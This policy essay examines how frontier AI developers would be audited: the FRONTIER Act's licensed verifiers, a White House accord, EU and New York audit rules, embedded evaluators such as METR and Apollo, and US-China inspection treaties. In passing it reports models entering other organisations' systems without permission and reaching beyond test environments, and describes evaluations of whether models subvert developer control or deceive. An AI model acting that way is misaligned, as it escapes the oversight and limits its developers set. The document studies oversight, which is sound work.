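The clause solves the problem only for the first licence. An IVO needs capacity for just "an engagement", so licensing one small organisation with room for one client would start the one-year countdown for every very large developer. At the end of that year they would all need an IVO, and there might still be only one. If the only IVO lost its licence, the duty would remain with nobody to fulfil it, which is the situation the clause was meant to prevent. The Government Accountability Office's annual report on the IVO market would alert Congress to a shortage but could not suspend the duty.

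The delay would also affect what evidence an IVO could find. Jim Germer, an accounting commentator, calls the Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision (Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*). The bill would require developers to keep audit reports and supporting material, but it would not generally require them to log safety decisions as they happen. An IVO that began work in mid-2028 would have to reconstruct what the company knew in 2027 from whatever records the company had chosen to keep.

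Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that Jack Clark said full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might arrive in 2027. If it does, the first compulsory IVO report could come a year or more after the development that most needed checking.

None of these deadlines has started to run, because the FRONTIER Act was still awaiting passage in October 2026. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

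### State audit laws that the bill would override

Section 9 of the Act has no delayed start. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing certain rules for AI developers, including rules on third-party audits and independent verification of catastrophic risk. The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

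Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside audits. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, identifies that requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and the otherwise similar laws in California and New York. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they can report using none. In 2024, the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

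The FRONTIER Act would remove the Illinois audit requirement on the day it became law, but federal compliance audits would not begin until a year later. If Illinois later decided that compliance audits were not enough, it could not add its own version of the IVO assessment, even if no IVO had been licensed to carry out the federal one. The bill bars states from imposing "new" substantive obligations, which a court might read as sparing laws already in force. The sponsors evidently read it differently, since their summary names the three existing laws.

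If the override took effect only when the federal duties began, states could keep their audit rules until federal auditors or IVOs were working.

### Anthropic's draft: a register without a licence

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too relies on private evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, but it would not license them. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own fitness, and the department could never set standards for them.

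Some of the draft's terms match the FRONTIER Act's. The company could pay its evaluator if the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also override much the same state laws. The response to a warning would be quite different. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim nevertheless thinks the draft's provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

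Removing the licence would remove all or most of the dormancy problem. With no plans to approve, a register can fill as soon as it opens, so the wait for a first evaluator would be short. But nobody would have checked whether the evaluators were any good. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, adds that the evaluator might well be the government's only source of information inside the company, and the company would have picked it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

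Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published policy ideas into legislative language, had been shared with a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company eventually wants. Cimino conceded that the wording on state law needed revising, and said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. Cimino defended letting a court decide whether to block a model, because that power is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the power is never used.

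The concession on standards matters more than it may seem. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding and access. The draft left the Commerce Department unable to do its part. Having states do the job would be better than having no one do it, but an evaluator working for one national company might then face several sets of standards, and each state would need its own experts to write them. The promised revision would have to settle who sets the standards, which again raises the question of how long that would take.

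### Whether verifiers would compete to be good

Bullock's objection to Anthropic's draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The Act's compliance auditors would not be licensed, and a developer could choose its auditor each year. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired would still have a reason to favor the result the client wants. Financial auditing carries a similar risk. Enron's auditor approved its accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for its compliance auditors.

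Defenders of a market can answer that the licence exists to prevent this race to the bottom. Verifiers that must satisfy a government before they can sell anything have a reason to compete on the quality of their methods. They can pay more than a government agency, hire faster, and change their tests without waiting for a new regulation, which matters when models change every few months. The FRONTIER Act also lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, so a small laboratory with expertise only in biological weapons could take part. These are serious advantages over the agency that senators wanted in 2023.

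These bills depend on the government being able to tell good verifiers from bad ones. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government judges them by outcomes, which would work for road accidents because they are frequent enough to count. The outcome in the FRONTIER Act is that a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the Act defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Such incidents should be rare even when safeguards are poor, so a careless IVO could have a spotless record for years. The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge it by its methods, which requires much of the expertise that private verification was supposed to make unnecessary for the government.

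IVOs would also have few customers. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies". If six developers qualified and three IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. The conflict-of-interest rules could reduce the pressure to please clients, for example by fixing contract lengths or having the government assign IVOs to developers. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write such rules but does not require either measure, and as it stands each developer would choose its own IVO.

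## Audit deadlines set before the auditors were in place

The FRONTIER Act would delay its most demanding requirement until a capable verifier is licensed. Three other mandates set deadlines before auditors were in place. New York City's deadline for auditing hiring software passed in 2023, and few employers published an audit. The European Union postponed its deadline for high-risk AI systems. Six American AI companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, under an accord that does not define "external auditor".

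### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

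The companies made four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work
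- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people

No law backs the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies were already doing some of what it covers or had promised to, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

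The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no report for two years, and still have met the deadline.

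The dates are also in an awkward order, because an audit needs stated criteria and the minimum standards for the controls are due a month after the auditor is. The companies will write those standards, but an auditor that arrives first may well help write them and would then be checking its own work.

Even the auditor's job is uncertain. Under the September text, the auditor would assess whether a company's controls are working. Under the December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, the auditor would "monitor model safety". An accountancy firm could do a fair job of checking that a company's controls work as the company says. Monitoring a model's safety takes people who can tell whether those controls address the right risks.

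Avani Desai, who runs the security-assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. None of the four commitments mentions publishing the assessments, so the public might never learn which company's was more rigorous.

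Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may try to fill these gaps themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they want to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The idea goes back to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). If the body sets rules for evaluators, the audited companies will have had a large say in what counts as a good audit.

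### Europe's high-risk rules

The accord's deadline is easy to meet because almost anyone can be the auditor. The EU's AI Act is much more restrictive. Where it requires an outside assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, only a notified body may do it. A member state must first set up a notifying authority. A laboratory or certification company then applies to that authority, which examines its competence and independence and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The new body can start work only after the period for objections, which is two weeks if it has an accreditation certificate and two months if it does not.

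The EU AI Act's provisions on notifying authorities applied from 2 August 2025, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. That left a year for member states to appoint the authorities, for the authorities to approve auditors, and for the auditors to assess systems. Many member states were late in appointing the authorities.

Many high-risk systems do not need a notified body. Companies that sell software for sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring credit may assess their own products. The main exceptions are some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and AI built into products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A company may assess its own biometric system only if it has applied harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards organisations write to detail the law's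 requirements.

The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations responsible for those standards, to deliver them by April 2025, but the standards were late too. The two delays made each other worse. Without standards, a maker of facial-recognition software could not assess itself and had to find a notified body, which then had little to assess the software against.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in a package called the digital omnibus, citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The package was also meant to cut costs for business, so the lack of assessors, though real, may also have been a convenient argument. The Commission wanted the rules to start some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by set final dates at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council, which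 represents the member states, preferred fixed dates, and the Commission's final dates became the start dates.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Unlike the FRONTIER Act's dormancy clause, the Commission's first version had a backstop.

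The EU had already had this problem with medical devices. A stricter regulation entered into force in May 2017 and required existing notified bodies to qualify again. The first did so in January 2019, about 20 months later. Capacity was still so short in 2023 that the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, to get new certificates. The notified bodies were experienced and were applying for a new version of a licence they already held. A body that has never assessed an AI system would probably take longer.

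### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers from using an automated tool to score or screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

To test a tool, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.2 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, though anyone suing under discrimination law could use the figure as evidence.

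The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had not finished the rules explaining it. After receiving many public comments, the department postponed enforcement to April and then to 5 July 2023.

Six months is a short delay by European standards. Few public audits appeared afterwards, though not really for lack of auditors. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 without audit reports were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. An employer that has decided it is exempt looks the same from outside as one that is ignoring the law.

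Auditors did offer their services. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the new trade for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not produced an effective auditing regime, partly because it left auditors, software vendors and employers to decide among themselves what its terms meant. The city's rules excluded auditors who had helped build the tool or had a financial interest in it, but did not require any qualification.

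The city also did little to find violations. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations and had received only two in two years. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools were misrouted. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

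Waiting for complaints was a poor way to enforce this law, because candidates who never learn that software rejected them won't know to complain. The accord has a similar weakness, since outsiders cannot see a company's internal controls and would not know if its auditor had missed something.

### The evaluators who exist now

Small research groups, many of them non-profit, have the most experience of examining frontier models from outside. The best known is METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is almost five times CAISI's budget, though the commitments may be spread over several years.

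METR's access has grown quickly, by agreement with the companies. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic showed it internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees (METR, 2025). In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise on the risks of AI agents working inside their own companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model produces before it answers (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

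A second review of Anthropic, on the risk from AI that automates research, depended heavily on what the company handed over. Anthropic gave METR a version of its report with five passages that the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as a result (METR (2026)). The review was useful, but METR was still reviewing Anthropic's own account of the risk. A reviewer with this kind of access can find a bad argument more easily than a fact that the company left out.

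In October Anthropic went further by starting to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is stricter than anything in the accord, but Anthropic applies it itself. Accenture announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture may well pass Anthropic's test because it is large enough not to depend on one client, but a regulator might have asked whether it should be selling a company's products while evaluating their safety.

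OpenAI's evaluators have narrower terms. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outsiders employee-level access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot program as much more restrictive than the promise.

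| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it; a further test of monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
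| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, on site |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's contract is the best documented. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal affects its conclusions (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits on its work as essential to the deal.

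On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, so that the group might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo may soon need the right to escalate such a dispute, as the IAEA could to its Board of Governors, but for now it can only publish a complaint. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose good partners and that the work is valuable, and also that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

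Apollo's six-person team is spending four months on one kind of risk at one company. The accord's first commitment covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as models that break into other systems. If each of the six signatories needed a team that size for each of these four risks, the audits would take 144 specialists. Many of them would have to leave better-paid jobs at the companies they would be examining.

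Concerns about trust further reduce the number of acceptable evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes how critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Evaluators are also targets for theft. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company that wants to limit an evaluator's access can cite such incidents with some justification.

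Assurance firms such as Schellman and A-LIGN know how to examine a company's controls, write a report that customers can rely on and repeat the work each year, but few have any record of testing whether a frontier model is deceiving them. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and a company called AIUC are trying to close this gap by offering a standard security examination combined with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. The product is for businesses that sell or use agents, and it would not show whether a model in training was sabotaging its successor.

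The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank, though it is sometimes listed among the auditors. Co-founder Miles Brundage describes its task as working out how to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal" (*The Launch of AVERI*).

### What the deadlines produced

The argument for setting a deadline early is that few people will train as auditors until companies have to hire them. The industry group TechNet called mandatory independent audits premature in comments to NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, for a 2024 report on AI accountability. Companies that don't want to be audited can keep making that objection until audits are required.

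Events since September give this view some support. OpenAI went from a promise to four signed agreements in just over two months, and Anthropic gave METR access within weeks of its pledge. But none of this was a response to the December date, which had not yet been set, and the pledges came before the accord itself. The pressure also created no new auditors. Every organisation in the table was already working, and METR had raised its money by August. Pressure did help auditors gain access, which was valuable because lack of access had been one of the main things holding them back.

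It is much less clear that pressure can produce standards or methods on schedule. Europe set a statutory date backed by large fines, and its standards were still not ready in time. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than auditors' methods, so a deadline based on today's methods may not suit the models that exist when it arrives.

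The opposite worry is that a deadline produces audits in name only, and New York is the best evidence. Auditors appeared, but employers decided for themselves whether they needed an audit, and the city rarely checked. The accord has the same loose definitions, and its deadline can be met with a signature. In Desai's scenario, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

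Both work for firms that sell assessments. Schellman provides the accredited AI assurance that Desai writes about, as Fortune discloses above her article, and rules requiring accreditation would favour it over an unaccredited research group. This is a reason to be wary of her proposed solution, but not much reason to doubt that the problem exists, since anyone can read the accord and see that the definitions are missing. NTIA reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it wrote that independent evaluations presented as audits would need criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

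The evaluators have interests of their own. Apollo offers a monitoring product, and any group that wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests some independence. But Goodfire's main readers at OpenAI are the researchers whose models it studies, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

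Of the arrangements published so far, Apollo's offers the best protection against an audit in name only, because readers will learn which questions the audit could not answer. The accord does not require this term, which appears in only one contract, so the other signatories could meet the 31 December deadline with an auditor who has agreed to say nothing.

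## International treaty proposals and the inspectors they assume

The Chinese government would have little reason to believe a report from an auditor chosen by OpenAI, though the White House may accept one. The US government would be just as wary of a Chinese company's auditor. A treaty would therefore need inspectors whom both governments accept, and supporters of treaties disagree about who should employ them. Some want a new world agency, while others want the United States and China to send their own inspectors into each other's companies and datacentres.

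Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and if each side were confident enough that the other was also constrained. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly add that governments can constrain AI development in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. No auditor yet has both governments' consent to carry out such audits.

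### From "IAEA for AI" to the UN debates of 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. A month later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an AI agency on the same model. *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the model appeals because nuclear institutions let countries share peaceful nuclear energy while controlling access to the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, for which the obvious counterpart in AI is the chip.

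Governments have so far created much weaker bodies than the treaty proposals assume. A UN advisory body decided in 2024 not to recommend an international AI agency yet. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can inspect anything. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

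An existing agency could do the inspections only if its members widened its mandate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) published a report on AI in March 2026 and wants AI companies to engage with it. But, as Tech Policy Press's *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out, the OPCW has no power to make a company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for review.

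Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency. This fairly describes what the UN has built since. Such an arrangement is less useful for inspection, because none of these institutions could enter a datacentre unless a treaty gave it the right.

### MIRI's two draft treaties

MIRI's technical governance team has published two versions of a detailed treaty. In both, governments would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. They would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. They would also bring almost all AI chips into declared facilities, under a rule covering any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost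 about $500,000 in 2025.

Two proposed treaties would rely on different inspectors. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online companion to MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the OPCW. According to its notes, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty could assign inspections to the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old, but an AI treaty would have to create its own agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would instead put the United States and China in charge. A Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations and set methods, and the two governments would supply many of the inspectors.

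| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |

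The 30-day rule would matter most in the agency's first months. With no staff to answer or ask for more time, the agency would approve every run by default. Under the US-China version, a run could not start until inspectors from both countries had signed, so a lack of inspectors would block training. The same draft would halt unmonitored chip factories and switch off any chips whose use the Technical Body could not verify.

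This is the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's dormancy clause, because the duty would apply immediately and the activity would have to wait until the verification body was ready. It is the safer choice, but a delay would disrupt existing AI services that people run on those chips every day. Governments would soon feel pressure to accept weak checks and turn the chips back on.

Under both versions, each country would have 120 days from entry into force to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The US-China version would also require an update at least every 90 days and 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. But it sets no date by which the Technical Body must have a director, a budget or inspectors, so countries could submit their registers before anyone is ready to check them.

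Scher and colleagues suggest ways to phase in verification. Countries could declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, so that the inspectors' work would grow in steps. Their longer plan begins with a joint declaration by two heads of state, whose countries test their methods for checking chip use before the full agreement takes effect. They present this plan as a hypothetical scenario and put no dates on its stages.

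The US-China version also has a weakness in its challenge inspections. Once the council approved an inspection, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 a year. But because the council decides by consensus and starts with two members, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving both a right to everything the Technical Body learns.

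Individual governments would do most of the enforcement. They could escalate from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, to military strikes on datacentres. A false alarm could start a war, so inspectors would need to be able to confirm that a country is complying as well as detect violations.

### Whom arms control treaties have sent

Past negotiators often had to choose between an agency's inspectors and the parties' own. In April 2026, researchers at a sprint held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre studied those choices using the centre's database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The database describes 99 verification mechanisms, and one treaty may contain several.

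Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%). In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected them in 26%, and an existing outside body did so in 21%. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the combined share for the two kinds of body at 47.4%, about ten times their share of bilateral mechanisms.

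The pattern is strong, but the evidence is thinner than 99 cases would suggest because the mechanisms come from only about thirty treaties (one team counts 31, the other 33). The database also records which inspectors a treaty provided for, not how well they worked. Even in multilateral agreements, just over half of the mechanisms relied on the parties themselves.

Two states can inspect each other without a new international agency. Each already has officials and intelligence analysts it trusts, and each can punish a refusal by closing its own sites. They need no shared payroll, headquarters or rules about which nationalities to hire. Wasil and colleagues describe how this worked under the START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals. A commission of officials from both countries oversaw the treaties and decided by consensus. The weakness is that nobody else can keep the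 inspections going if one of the two stops cooperating, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped allowing them.

Inspection between pairs of states becomes unmanageable when many states take part. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 18,528 for the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most of those states could not staff even one team of experts, and a small state has little to withhold in response if a large one refuses a visit. An agency needs only one staff and one set of methods, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a neutral agency's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This may be why institutional bodies conduct nine of the database's 13 challenge mechanisms, since these are the most likely to involve an accusation.

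### The agency proposed at Uppsala

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need an inspectorate of its own, with the OPCW as its institutional model. It would have three layers:

- a global monitoring network, drawing on power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud use and data that companies volunteer
- on-site inspections, either routine visits to the largest facilities or responses to an anomaly or a state's request
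- automatic challenge inspections, which a large enough anomaly in computing activity would set off without any state having to make an accusation

Treaty proposals that include an automatic trigger for inspections do so because states have tended not to call for a challenge inspection when the suspect had a great power as its patron. The idea is attractive, but someone would first have to define what counts as an anomaly. Suppose the monitoring network watched 1,000 sites and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month. Inspectors would then face ten false alarms a month, or 120 a year, in addition to any real violations. Great powers would also have to give up the discretion over inspections that has protected their allies.

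Chennery and colleagues, using the same database, recommend that governments start with bilateral oversight of AI companies while preparing for an international inspectorate. Both teams could be right, since one describes what a worldwide treaty would eventually need and the other describes what could begin soon.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes the quickest version of the bilateral approach. It develops an idea from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Under its proposal for Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and could visit datacentres and question staff. AI agents would help them search the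 material for possible violations.

Inspectors with this access could enforce rules they could not check by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. They could examine the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work alone, and measure how much a model improved in post-training, the training that follows its first large run.

The commentary's central claim is that none of this requires new technology. That is right about access. People can already read logs and interview engineers, and METR has done some of this inside American companies. But the company produces the logs, and checking them against what the chips actually did still requires research. The commentary's answer is to have inspectors sit beside the people doing the work. That should expose most cheating in a company whose staff are free to talk. It would be much less reliable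 if a government helped the company deceive them, perhaps by moving a forbidden project to another building with separate staff.

Inspectors who use the company's own AI agents let the company control part of the inspection, while bringing their own agents gives a rival government's software access to the company's secrets.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more cautious. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing. Whole-Lab Inspection can avoid most of that research because it gives up the secrecy the research is meant to protect, so its readiness depends on whether two governments would accept that loss.

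*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes checks that chips are only running permitted models from checks that training stays within agreed limits. The first kind would suit a complete pause on training, while the second would allow some training to continue but is arguably more technically demanding. Whole-Lab Inspection would do the second kind of check and also judge whether a piece of research makes models safer or merely more capable.

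The commentary also expects the scheme to start quickly if a political shock prompted it. Domestic inspections could begin that fast, since Anthropic gave METR employee-like access within weeks of promising it. Foreign inspectors would take longer because they would need visas, some kind of security clearance and a legal right to enter private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until 1998. Lawmakers might move faster after a serious enough scare, but someone would still have to recruit the inspectors.

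### How many people it would take

Suppose a deal covered 12 companies and 100 large datacentres, and each site had as many resident inspectors as the United States kept outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, which was thirty. The total would be

(12 + 100) × 30 = 3,360 people

That is twelve times the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021, and more than thirty times the roughly 100 at the OPCW.

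A team of thirty inspectors, as at Votkinsk, may be too large for a datacentre and too small for a company. The Votkinsk inspectors watched what left the gate, whereas Whole-Lab Inspection would require inspectors to follow the work of hundreds or thousands of researchers. A low estimate for a datacentre is two inspectors, as many as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident at each commercial nuclear plant. A middle estimate is about ten, since a datacentre might need two people on duty around the clock. That is 336 hours a week, which takes between eight and nine full-time staff before allowing for leave and illness.

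| Inspectors at each site | 12 companies | 100 datacentres | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two everywhere | 24 | 200 | 224 |
| Thirty per company, ten per datacentre | 360 | 1,000 | 1,360 |
| Thirty everywhere | 360 | 3,000 | 3,360 |

All three totals assume that each site hosts only the other country's inspectors. They would double if both countries kept a team at every site. They also assume only 100 datacentres, though MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover far more sites. This is one practical reason MIRI demands that countries move their chips into fewer buildings.

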